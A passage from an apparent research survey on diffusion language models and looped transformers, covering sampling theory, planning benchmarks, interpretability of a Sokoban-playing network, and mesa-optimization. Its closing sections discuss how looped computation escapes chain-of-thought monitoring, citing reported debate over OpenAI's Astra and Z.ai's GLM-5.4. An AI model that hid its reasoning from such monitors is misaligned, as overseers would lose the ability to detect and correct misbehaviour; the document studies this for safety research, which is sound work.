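| Likeliest token at the first step | fish (0.60) | and (0.99) | chips (0.60) | please (0.98) |
| Text after step 1 | blank | and | blank | please |
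| Text after step 2 | fish or ham | and | chips or eggs | please |

The second step fills two blanks at once, and the model draws each token separately, so it writes "fish and eggs" or "ham and chips" 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. A third step solves the problem by letting the model fill one blank at a time. If it writes "fish" first, the probability of "chips" then rises to almost 1. Always taking the most likely token would also avoid the mismatch here, but the model would then never write "ham and eggs", and in longer texts the most likely tokens at different positions may not fit together.

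### Speed against consistency

The café mismatch is an instance of a general result in *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025). With a suitable schedule of $T$ steps, the sampling error is at most of the order of

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{L} I(x_i;\,x_{\text{rest}})+\varepsilon,$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much the other tokens reveal about token $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the error left over from training. In the café, the dish and its accompaniment each contribute about 0.97 bits, while "and" and "please" contribute nothing. Doubling the number of steps halves the first term but leaves the second alone.

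Generating text in fewer steps than there are tokens doesn't make a model proportionally faster. In LLaDA, each new token can change the vectors at every position, so the model can't use an ordinary key-value cache and has to process the whole text again at every step. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares a small diffusion model with GPT-2 medium on texts of 1,024 tokens. The diffusion model matched GPT-2's fluency in 32 steps, or one pass for every 32 tokens, but was only 2.28 times as fast.

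### Why early choices stick

In LLaDA, "remasking" applies only to predictions made in the current step, so the model cannot take back a token it kept in an earlier step. If the café model settles on "ham" and later evidence favours "fish", it can only make the rest of the text fit "ham".

This also limits the number of useful steps. If a step keeps none of its predictions, the text stays the same, and a network that receives only the text would make the same predictions again. An answer of 256 tokens therefore allows at most 256 useful steps, however hard the question. Feng and colleagues mention samplers that reuse the previous output whenever the text has not changed.

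A sampler that could blank out tokens it has already filled in would remove this limit. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, say that much recent research focuses on the inability to undo earlier decisions. A sampler that can undo them also needs a way to detect mistakes and a rule for stopping, since it no longer stops by running out of blanks.

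### Adaptive step counts and early stopping

The number of steps can vary with the text if the sampler keeps every prediction above a confidence threshold instead of a preset number of predictions. With a threshold of 0.9, the café model would keep "and" and "please" at the first step. At the second step, neither remaining prediction reaches 0.9, so the sampler has to keep the more confident one. It fills the last blank at the third step, whereas a stock phrase might need only one step in total.

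Like the halting heads of looped models, this rule responds to uncertainty, which is a poor guide to where computation helps. The café model uses a whole step to choose between fish and ham, although no amount of computation would reveal what the next customer wants.

The model predicts every remaining blank at every step, so a complete draft is always available and sampling can stop early. A sampler can accept the whole draft once the model is confident enough in its least certain token. LLaDA can also generate text in blocks from left to right, filling the blanks within each block in any order. Generation can then stop after the block that contains the end-of-text marker, without processing the blanks beyond it.

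### LLaDA and its successors

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9 on MMLU exam questions, against 65.4 for Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8 and Llama 57.6. Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model trained on 18 trillion tokens, scored 74.2 and 70.4 respectively, although those two figures come from another team's evaluation.

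Later models have grown or improved on this recipe:

- Dream, with 7 billion parameters, starts from Qwen2.5 and converts it to diffusion by further training.
- Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled diffusion language models up to 100 billion parameters.
- iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, appeared in June 2026. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that it has a better average score than earlier bidirectional diffusion models, including LLaDA and Dream, and concedes that LLaDA had remained behind Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

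Speed is the main attraction of Inception Labs' Mercury and Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the efficiency of parallel decoding as well established, citing work from both companies.

Word order may explain part of the difficulty with ordinary text. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured how well a trained diffusion model predicts the same texts in different orders. The model's loss was 3.17 from left to right and 3.25 in random order. An autoregressive model trains only on the easier left-to-right order, while a diffusion model has to learn every order. An earlier study estimated that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much training compute as autoregression to reach the same likelihood. Nie and colleagues object that diffusion training gives only a bound on the likelihood,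 and report that LLaDA performed about as well as their own autoregressive models on six benchmarks at equal compute.

### Countdown: using the end to choose the beginning

The case for planning starts with number puzzles. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, generated 500,000 such problems and tested on targets they had held out of training. Their diffusion model, MGDM, gives extra weight in training to tokens it predicts badly. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

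| Model | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 85M parameters | 95.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 13B, fine-tuned on the same data | 96.5 | 51.1 | 7.4 |
| MGDM, 6M | 98.1 | 52.0 | 27.0 |
| MGDM, 85M | 99.5 | 91.5 | 46.6 |

An autoregressive model trained on written-out search attempts solved 54.2% of problems with four numbers. D3PM, an older diffusion model of the same size as MGDM, solved 83.1%, so MGDM's training method explains only part of its advantage.

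Asked to make 87 from 16, 4, 40 and 51, the autoregressive model wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, and finally 11 + 64 = 87. The first two equations are correct, but 11 and 64 cannot be combined to make 87, and the third equation is false. One correct solution is 16 / 4 = 4, 40 + 51 = 91 and 91 − 4 = 87. Across the model's answers, 48.9% of third equations contained a calculation error, compared with 0.2% of first equations. Ye and colleagues call this "the regretful compromise". A diffusion model can work out the last equation before it commits to the first.

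MGDM gets part of that advantage from a single denoising step. With one step, it solved 75% of the four-number problems, which accounts for about two-thirds of its lead over the autoregressive model. On five-number problems, one step solved only 12.7%, and most of the lead came from later steps. There are up to 3,888 ways to combine four numbers and 233,280 ways to combine five, so extra steps mattered most where there were more possible solutions to search. This resembles the pattern required by the first test for open-ended search, but MGDM had also trained on five-number problems.

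The experiment shows that the parts of the model's solutions fit together better, but not that the model compares combinations. A good filling order and a view of the whole text can also produce this improvement. The model outputs only one solution, and its accuracy is consistent with either comparing many candidates within a pass or using learned rules of thumb to find a good one.

A comparison with GPT-4 also gives little evidence about search. On the related game of 24, MGDM solved 76% of problems, and GPT-4 solved 74% using an external program that explored alternatives and 186 times as many tokens. But MGDM had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar problems, while GPT-4 had seen five examples in its prompt.

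Ye and colleagues found a similar advantage in path-finding. Their graphs had one correct path and one distracting path, and the planning distance measured how far ahead a model had to look to tell them apart. With 50,000 training examples, a three-layer diffusion model was perfect at every distance, while an autoregressive model of the same size did barely better than guessing beyond a distance of one. Larger autoregressive models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, failed at some distances, but a fine-tuned Llama 7B succeeded at all of them. In a test on logical formulas, the diffusion model's lead grew as the number of variables rose from five to nine. Nine variables allow only 512 assignments, so the searches in this test were very small.

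General-purpose diffusion models may gain less. *LaDiR* (2025), which tests a different kind of diffusion model on four-number Countdown, reports that its model beat a fine-tuned Llama 8B by more than 25% and a fine-tuned LLaDA 8B by more than 20%. This suggests that LLaDA's lead over Llama was modest.

### Sudoku: choosing the next cell

Ye and colleagues also report that a diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved every Sudoku in their test set, while a fine-tuned Llama 13B solved 32.9%. Their puzzles were probably easy, since Kim and colleagues found that a model of the same size with a similar decoding rule solved only 18.51% of another set.

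They then changed the rule for choosing the next cell to fill, so that it picks the cell with the largest margin between the probabilities of its top two digits. The usual rule picks the cell whose top digit has the highest probability. Suppose one cell has 5 at 0.50 and 7 at 0.48, and another has 3 at 0.45 and five other digits at 0.11 each. The usual rule fills the first cell, even though 5 and 7 are almost equally likely there. The margin rule fills the second, because its margin is 0.45 − 0.11 = 0.34, compared with 0.50 − 0.48 = 0.02 for the first.

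| Method | Ordinary puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random order | 6.88% | 3.62% |
| Diffusion, highest probability | 18.51% | 9.44% |
| Diffusion, largest margin | 89.49% | 49.88% |
| Autoregressive, taught a good order for each puzzle | 87.18% | 32.57% |

The three diffusion rows use the same weights. The autoregressive model had seven times as many parameters but solved only 9.73% of the ordinary puzzles when it wasn't taught an order. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the highest-probability rule raised accuracy from 76.9% to 98.5%, and the margin rule did about as well.

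Kim and colleagues attribute the gains to the uneven difficulty of the blanks. If a text contains a password and a code computed from it by a one-way function, a model given the password can learn to compute the code, but no practical method recovers the password from the code. Random masking trains a model in both directions. Kim and colleagues prove that similar imbalances arise in much less contrived data. A model that fails at the hard blanks can still succeed if the sampler uses the model's confidence to fill the easy ones first and their answers make the others easy.

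This is planning in the sense of choosing a good order for filling in the digits. The ordinary puzzles illustrate this because seven fixed strategies solve all of them without backtracking. The harder ones need a strategy outside that list, backtracking, or both, but the model solved half of them. It can't have backtracked in the grid, since the sampler never changes a digit it has kept. It may have ruled out wrong digits within a pass, used a strategy it learned indirectly, or guessed well. Kim and colleagues did not test which.

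### Chess: one imagined continuation

Chess is a harder test of the claim, since a good move depends on the opponent's best reply. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffuSearch, a small diffusion model trained to predict how a game will continue. From the current board, it fills in the best move, the resulting board, the best reply, and so on, for four moves in total. The chess engine Stockfish supplied the moves for training. The model fills in the whole continuation over 20 denoising steps, then plays the first move in it.

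They compared it with transformers of the same design trained on the same 100,000 games. One predicts a move directly. Another estimates the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value. A third combines the move predictor with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), an algorithm that repeatedly explores promising sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they reach.

| Player | Elo rating | Agreement with Stockfish | Puzzles solved |
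|---|---|---|---|
| Direct move prediction | 1467 | 36.58% | 20.83% |
| The same with 100 MCTS simulations | 1469 | 38.05% | 20.71% |
| Value of every legal move | 1521 | 39.76% | 24.25% |
| DiffuSearch | 1995 | 48.66% | 58.46% |
| Stockfish | 2689 | 100% | 99.10% |

DiffuSearch has a large lead over the tree search, but the tree search was weak. It added only two Elo points to direct prediction, perhaps because it relied on a value network rated just 1078 Elo by itself. Ye and colleagues suggest that errors in this network explain why adding simulations eventually stopped helping. The result doesn't show that denoising can replace a competent search such as Stockfish's, and Stockfish remained almost 700 points ahead of DiffuSearch.

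A second experiment, with 10,000 games, varied the futures used in training:

| Future in the training data | Agreement with Stockfish |
|---|---|
| None | 22.10% |
| Random moves and unrelated boards | 22.69% |
| Random moves and the boards they lead to | 39.47% |
| Stockfish's moves and the boards they lead to | 41.31% |

About 90% of the gain came from futures in which both sides move at random. A model can learn from these how moves change the board, but not how a strong opponent would reply. Stockfish's replies added less than two points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning the game's mechanics, and much less from following good lines of play.

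Other results also fit this reading. In the model trained on 10,000 games, the first predicted move was almost always legal, but the fourth was legal only half the time. Adding attention layers helped more than adding denoising steps, so much of the useful computation happened within each pass. Training the model to output the whole future at once failed, at 20.61%, which shows that partial masking during training mattered.

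DiffuSearch looks ahead in the sense that it writes a continuation whose early moves and boards are mostly sound. It writes only one, though, and the sampler never compares it with another. The network might compare moves in its hidden states, but these experiments measured only its output. The model's horizon is also fixed, so it can't respond to a harder position by looking deeper than it was trained to. To extend the horizon, Ye and colleagues lengthened the text and mainly trained a separate model for each depth, up to seven.

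### Whole-sequence correctness

A text can be fluent long before it is right. If each of 200 tokens is correct with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the whole text is correct only 13% of the time. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for masked diffusion. For simple languages in which each word depends on the previous few, the number of steps needed for near-optimal perplexity does not grow with the length of the text. But for some slightly richer languages, in which a changing hidden state governs the words, there is a constant $C$ such that a model running

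$$T=C\,L$$

steps on a text of length $L$ still produces an invalid sequence more than half the time. Reliable correctness then requires steps at least in proportion to length, which removes the advantage over writing one token at a time.

Their experimental results are consistent with this. On artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, about 64 steps were enough to match an autoregressive model's perplexity. Some sequences were still invalid after 2,048 steps, while the autoregressive model produced none. On school maths, the accuracy of a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters fell sharply when it used fewer steps than there were tokens in its answers, which averaged about 30. Using more steps than that improved accuracy only slightly.

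The proof concerns samplers that fill blanks in random order. Kim and colleagues' Sudoku results show how much a better order can help, and Svete and Sabharwal explain why. A model that had to be accurate in every order would have to predict the final answer directly from the question, before any of the working is filled in, so it could solve only what a transformer can already solve in one pass. A sampler that chooses which blanks to fill first can leave the answer until the working is in place.

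### When a free order skips the hard choices

Choosing the easy blanks first can also hurt performance. Ni and colleagues compared free-order decoding with strict left-to-right decoding in the same diffusion models (LLaDA, its update LLaDA 1.5, and Dream) on two maths and two coding benchmarks. All runs filled in one token per step, so mismatches between tokens filled in together can't explain the results.

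They counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeded. With one attempt, free order was competitive and often better, but left-to-right decoding pulled ahead as $k$ grew. With 1,024 attempts per problem on the HumanEval coding test, 21.3% of the problems were solved only from left to right and 0.6% only in free order. LLaDA also solved fewer problems at 8, 32 and 128 attempts when they enlarged the blocks within which it could choose its order.

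The tokens that free-order decoding puts off are often words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since", where an argument can take several directions. A model decoding left to right has to pick a direction there, and different attempts pick different ones. In free order, the model first writes the easier text that follows, and by the time it returns to the connecting word, only one choice fits. Ni and colleagues measured this as a sharp drop in entropy at those words.

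The finding is evidence against the idea that being free to generate tokens in any order makes these models explore more. But it concerns variety across separate attempts, so it does not show whether the network compares alternatives within a single run. Ni and colleagues applied the finding by training LLaDA with reinforcement learning in left-to-right order only. The model reached 89.1% on GSM8K and could still decode several tokens in parallel.

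Delaying uncertain tokens helps when they contain the answer. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) asked models to state the answer before the reasoning. Autoregressive models became much less accurate because they had to generate the answer before the reasoning it depended on. Masked diffusion models largely kept their accuracy because they had low confidence in the answer tokens and left them blank until the reasoning had settled. The paper also identifies cases where this advantage is smaller. Both sets of results follow from the same confidence rule, which helps when a hard token depends on easier ones and hurts when the easier ones should depend on it.

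These models can also benefit from an external plan, such as the short one that an autoregressive model writes for a diffusion model in *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026). The plan made up 24% of the sequence but received 43% of the attention at the first denoising step. It helped most on problems with a chain of reasoning steps, and it worsened results on Sudoku, where written advice was either too vague to use or too long. A diffusion model that already planned its reasoning steps well would gain less from this help, though the plans could also add knowledge the model lacked.

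### Diffusion as a looped transformer

In theory, denoising is about as powerful as looping. Svete and Sabharwal prove that masked diffusion models and padded looped transformers, whose blank tokens provide working space, can solve the same problems in the same number of steps, apart from differences in the space they need. With $N$ input tokens, $P$ output or padding tokens, $T$ steps and a looped model of width $D$, their result is

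$$\text{Diffusion}[T,P]\subseteq\text{Looped}[T,P]\subseteq\text{Diffusion}[T,(N+P)D].$$

The factor $D$ arises because a loop passes full hidden vectors from one iteration to the next, while a diffusion model passes only the text. Anything the network computes about a blank is lost after the step unless it becomes a token. To imitate a loop with 100 input tokens, 100 padding tokens and a width of 10, a diffusion model may need (100 + 100) × 10 = 2,000 output tokens. The same loss affects search. At each step the model has probabilities for alternative tokens at every blank, but it keeps no record of alternative plans unless it outputs them as tokens.

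Like a loop, a diffusion model can work on independent parts of a problem in parallel. In Svete and Sabharwal's example, it evaluates an arithmetic expression in three steps, where a chain of thought takes 11. On regular languages it needs $\log N$ steps, the same as a loop. For problems that probably have no fast parallel solution, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, Svete and Sabharwal expect an autoregressive chain of thought to be more efficient because it can use a key-value cache.

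The theorem assumes that the sampler can rewrite tokens it has already filled in, although a sampler that can't do this can imitate one that can if it has more output space. The theorem also assumes an ideal "planner", the component that decides which positions to fill. Whether training produces such a planner is an open question. Svete and Sabharwal point to evidence that transformers struggle to learn the modular counting their constructions use.

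## What has been found inside the iterations

A network's output rarely shows whether the network compared alternatives before producing it, so several groups have examined the hidden states of networks that repeat their computation. The best evidence of search comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The evidence from looped language models is much weaker.

### A network that plays Sokoban

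In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull them, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play it by model-free reinforcement learning. Such a network learns from rewards alone, without a separate program to simulate or search through moves.

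Their network, called DRC, has a stack of recurrent convolutional layers and runs the whole stack several times before each move. Each run is a tick. In the main version, which has three layers and three ticks, the state after move $t$ is

$$s_t=f(f(f(s_{t-1},i_t),i_t),i_t),$$

where $f$ is the stack of three layers and $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board. Each move therefore takes nine layers in sequence. The state carries over to the next move, so a 30-move solution involves a chain of 270 layers.

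DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps before its first move, it performed about 5% better on medium-difficulty levels. They count this benefit from extra time as one of three behavioural signs of planning. However, DRC did not need to repeat its layers within a move. A version with nine separate layers and one tick per move learned more slowly but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for the main version.

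### Where extra time helps and where it stops

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of DRC and studied how extra computing time affected its play in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Six idle steps, or 18 ticks, raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. Of all medium levels, 6.9% went from failed to solved and 2.2% went from solved to failed. Levels with longer solutions benefited more. On the newly solved levels, the network without extra time had placed its first box about four steps too early. Beyond 16 idle steps, the success rate fell slightly.

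The network also takes extra time without being made to, sometimes by walking in a circle without touching a box. Adding six idle steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the experimenters replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the network followed the same path as it had after the circle for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Training had therefore produced a form of adaptive computation without a halting head.

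To test larger levels, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues replaced the output module, which works only on 10 × 10 grids, with a simple readout that works at any size. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions. It solved one level only with 32 or more idle steps and another only with 128. These cases fit the first test for open-ended search, which is whether extra computation solves problems harder than those in training, but on most collections of levels, idle steps beyond the first two to four brought no further benefit.

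The network had a firmer limit on zig-zag corridors, which are long but straightforward levels. It solved them up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however much time it had.

### Reading the plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to look for a plan in DRC's state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square, yet did much better than a probe that read the board itself. Drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate over 15 extra ticks, which suggests that the network was improving its plan.

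To find out whether the network uses these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's learned direction for "never" to the hidden state. At the start of the long route, they added the direction that leads along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route:

| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random directions of similar size |
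|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The experimenters chose the new route in advance, so this is good evidence for the third test, that specific changes have predictable effects. They had to repeat the "never" part at every step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that when they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead, much as the maze networks recovered from interference.

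A network can make a plan of this kind without a loop. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network with no memory between moves, and a probe could read future box movements from it about as well as from DRC. The plan formed across the network's early and middle layers. But the network had to rebuild the plan at every move, so extra steps could not improve it.

### How the network builds and selects routes

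*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the planning procedure in the weights. DRC's three layers have 96 channels, each a map with one number per square. The paper identifies 59 of them as path channels, which store the plan. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box there will later move right. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

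The network builds a route as follows:

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets mark the first squares of possible routes.
2. Other weights extend these routes, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension.
4. The negative values spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
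5. Where two directions compete on the same square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were present after the first tick, with similar values, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the experimenters removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active, which shows that the network uses those connections to select between them. This satisfies the second test, because the state held two alternatives with a value attached to each.

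The values measure a route's quality only crudely. They do not fall as the route gets longer, even though training penalized the network 0.1 points per move. The network still tends to choose short routes because they connect the box to its target first. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. When routes are equally good, the network chooses between them using a built-in bias towards one direction.

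The two Taufeeque papers, which share several authors, reach different conclusions about whether DRC searches. The 2024 paper reports, with low confidence, that it does not, because the team found no value attached to each plan. The number of idle steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm. The 2025 paper argues that the channel values serve as a value function and that DRC is a mesa-optimizer. DRC does meet the definition of internal search for single-box routes, but there is less evidence that it compares complete plans for all the boxes. In one level, it kept swapping two boxes on and off the same target.

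The circuit also suggests why extra time stops helping. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, apparently because long routes no longer faded. If fading also caused the zig-zag failures, the learned weights were too weak, and more ticks could not have helped. The team found the main mechanisms in four other training runs, but all were in Sokoban, where each part of the hidden state corresponds to a square on the board, and language has no such correspondence.

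### Huginn's answers between iterations

Huginn's output layers can turn the state after any iteration into a prediction. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, used this to follow its preferences on multiple-choice questions over 32 iterations. The table compares its choice at each point with its final choice, for 128 MMLU exam questions:

| Iteration | Wrong, later right | Right, later wrong | Wrong, later a different wrong answer | Same as final answer |
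|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 31 | 62 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 67 |
| 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | 72 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 108 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 120 |

By iteration 16, Huginn had reached its final answer on 84% of the questions, and the remaining iterations made slightly more answers wrong than they corrected. Earlier iterations improved accuracy, but many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Final accuracy on these questions was only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, so much of the early switching may have been close to guessing.

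The scores kept changing after the answers had settled. If the log-probabilities of all four options fall by 1, for example, their order stays the same. A stopping rule that waits for the scores to stop changing will therefore often run the model longer than necessary. The tests that Luo and Yu use to find earlier stopping points require the completed run, so they can't serve as an exit rule.

They also tested whether it mattered which option received which score change. They took the change in each of the four options' scores between an intermediate iteration and the last one, and reassigned these changes among the options in every possible order. On MMLU, Huginn's leading option stayed in front 78% of the time in the actual runs, compared with 82% under the reassignments, so the actual updates were slightly more likely to overturn the leader. This could come from comparing the options or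 from correcting an early bias towards one answer label. Ouro showed no clear difference.

Scores for several options are weak evidence of internal search, because the prompt supplies the options and any language model gives a probability to each. To pass the second test, a study would have to find alternatives that the model generated itself, such as two ways of solving a maths problem.

### Fixed points, cycles and repeated stages

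Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 iterations on school maths problems and measured how far each model's earlier hidden states were from its last. The states settled quickly in Huginn, in a smaller model called Parcae and in a Llama model converted to loop, but kept drifting in Ouro.

When a core of several layers settles, each layer reaches its own fixed point. In a three-layer core, the state might go from A to B to C and back to A in every iteration, so it still changes from layer to layer, but each iteration repeats the one before. Blayney and colleagues prove that each layer's attention pattern must then settle too. Geiping and colleagues had seen other behaviour in Huginn, such as states that keep orbiting, but Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed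 point.

Many tokens may gain little even from a second iteration, as You and colleagues found in their converted Qwen3 models. They measured only the loss, so the hidden states may have kept changing.

Before the states settle, each iteration resembles a complete pass through an ordinary model. Ordinary transformers tend to mix information between tokens in some layers and refine the next-token prediction in later ones. Blayney and colleagues found that the loops often repeat these stages within every iteration. In the converted Llama, the loop repeats only the middle stages, while the prelude and coda handle the first and last. This repetition looks more like refinement than exploration, but the researchers measured attention patterns and predictions and did not look for alternative plans.

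Whether a model settles depends largely on its design. In untrained 12-layer models, feeding the input into every iteration usually made the loop stable, and leaving it out always made the loop unstable. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation was unstable even with the input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for feeding in the input repeatedly. Without it, the possible fixed points depend only on the weights, and for almost all weights they are isolated. If the state is also bounded, there are finitely many, and the input can affect the settled state only by determining which one the loop reaches.

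Some looped networks compute useful results even though their hidden state never converges. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) describes a looped transformer whose hidden state nearly repeats every four iterations (average cosine similarity 0.95). The paper interprets this as a small machine that cycles through four states. Such a machine can keep count on an input of any length, but it follows a fixed procedure without searching among alternatives.

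### A digit-by-digit schedule

The clearest procedure found in a looped transformer is also for a task that doesn't require search. Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, trained one-layer looped transformers with PonderNet halting to add numbers written with the last digit first. Models trained with different maximum lengths stayed above 99% accuracy on numbers up to 1.8 times their maximum training length, or about 36 digits for a model trained on up to 20.

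The digits of the answer become readable one at a time inside the loop. Later digits take more iterations, and each digit's hidden state changes most just as the correct digit appears. The halting probability then rises, so the network stops when the digit is ready. The number of iterations grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length, as in long addition by hand. This approach is much slower than the doubling methods a loop could use in theory.

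A version that always ran 40 iterations learned the training lengths but did much worse on longer numbers. This suggests that learned halting helped the network find a procedure it could extend, although Ibrahimli and colleagues ran that version only once. They also made no interventions, so the schedule is well supported as a description, but its causal role is untested. The network passes the first test over a moderate range, as column addition would.

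### Whether a running-time penalty discourages search

Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on running time to make learned search less likely. A heuristic has to be learned once, during training, and then takes little computation to use, whereas search takes more computation on every input. Penalizing running time, as the ponder cost does, should therefore shift work from the trained network to the training process.

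Their model of the choice between heuristics and search can include this charge. Suppose that a network tries candidates one per iteration. Choosing the best of $2^x$ candidates gives $x$ bits of optimization and takes $2^x$ iterations. With a charge of $\tau$ bits per iteration, the best amount of search becomes

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x-\tau\,2^x .$$

With $f(x)=10x$ and $N=20$, each bit of search yields a net gain of half a bit after subtracting its training overhead. Without a penalty ($\tau=0$), more search is always better. The best number of candidates is about 72 at $\tau=0.01$ and about 7 at $\tau=0.1$, while at $\tau=1$ the network should not search at all. Increasing the penalty therefore shortens the search over a wide range of $\tau$ before eliminating it.

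A ponder cost also penalizes the number of iterations, regardless of how many candidates each one tries. If each iteration can try 16 candidates at once, a penalty of 0.1 still allows about seven iterations, which together cover about 115 candidates. Training with this penalty could therefore lead to a wider search, like that of DRC in Sokoban, which extends many routes in the same tick.

DRC also shows that search can persist in practice under a running-time penalty. It lost 0.1 points for every step, including those it spent walking in circles, and gained 10 points for finishing a level. A six-step pause loses 0.6 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about six percentage points. Training also valued later rewards less, so a pause has to help somewhat more than that. Six idle steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points on average, so pausing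 on every medium level would probably reduce the total reward, but pausing only on levels where it helps enough could increase it.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining the network with an option to stand still. The lower they set the penalty for standing still, the more often the network did so instead of walking in circles, but the total number of steps it used to gain time in these two ways stayed roughly constant.

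A high enough penalty prevents repeated computation, as in one of Graves's experiments. But it stops long addition as readily as search, because it penalizes any long chain of steps. Ibrahimli and colleagues suspect that even PonderNet's milder pressure towards short runs limited how far their addition networks could extrapolate. A penalty that only shortens search also leaves the network's objective in place, so that objective may still differ from the one used in training.

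## Looped layers in commercial models and the readability of reasoning

The computation in a looped model's iterations does not appear in the text it writes. This matters to AI companies because they watch for misbehaviour partly by reading their models' chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several companies, called such monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. A year later, its authors were arguing over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt were among those on opposite sides, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

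### The evidence about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), its source was one anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Pachocki replied in a post that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra loops its layers, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to his post.

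*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) treats Astra's looping as fact and reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. But Pachocki doesn't mention loops in the statement Raschka quotes, and Raschka points out that the statement would fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers equally well. Raschka still thinks it highly likely that Astra loops.

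Pachocki promised more details, but OpenAI's later publications have added little. Its launch page does not mention looping. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study that Pachocki co-authored, reports that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without written steps. Its summary does not name the changes or say whether Astra has them. In December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped. Astra is therefore probably looped, but this is unconfirmed, and none of these statements gives the number of passes or says whether the model can set it.

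### Two fixed passes in GLM-5.4

The evidence for GLM-5.4 is firmer because its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, disclosed the loop. Z.ai announced the model in November 2026 with 28 layers that run twice. An earlier version, GLM-5.2, has 78 layers, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. If GLM-5.4 also has 78 layers, including the 28 that run twice, each token passes through 78 + 28 = 106 layers, 36% more than in GLM-5.2.

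The model runs every token through the looped layers twice, whether the token completes a stock phrase or a hard calculation, so its depth is fixed rather than set by a learned halting mechanism. It can use more computation on a hard problem only by generating more tokens, as an ordinary model does.

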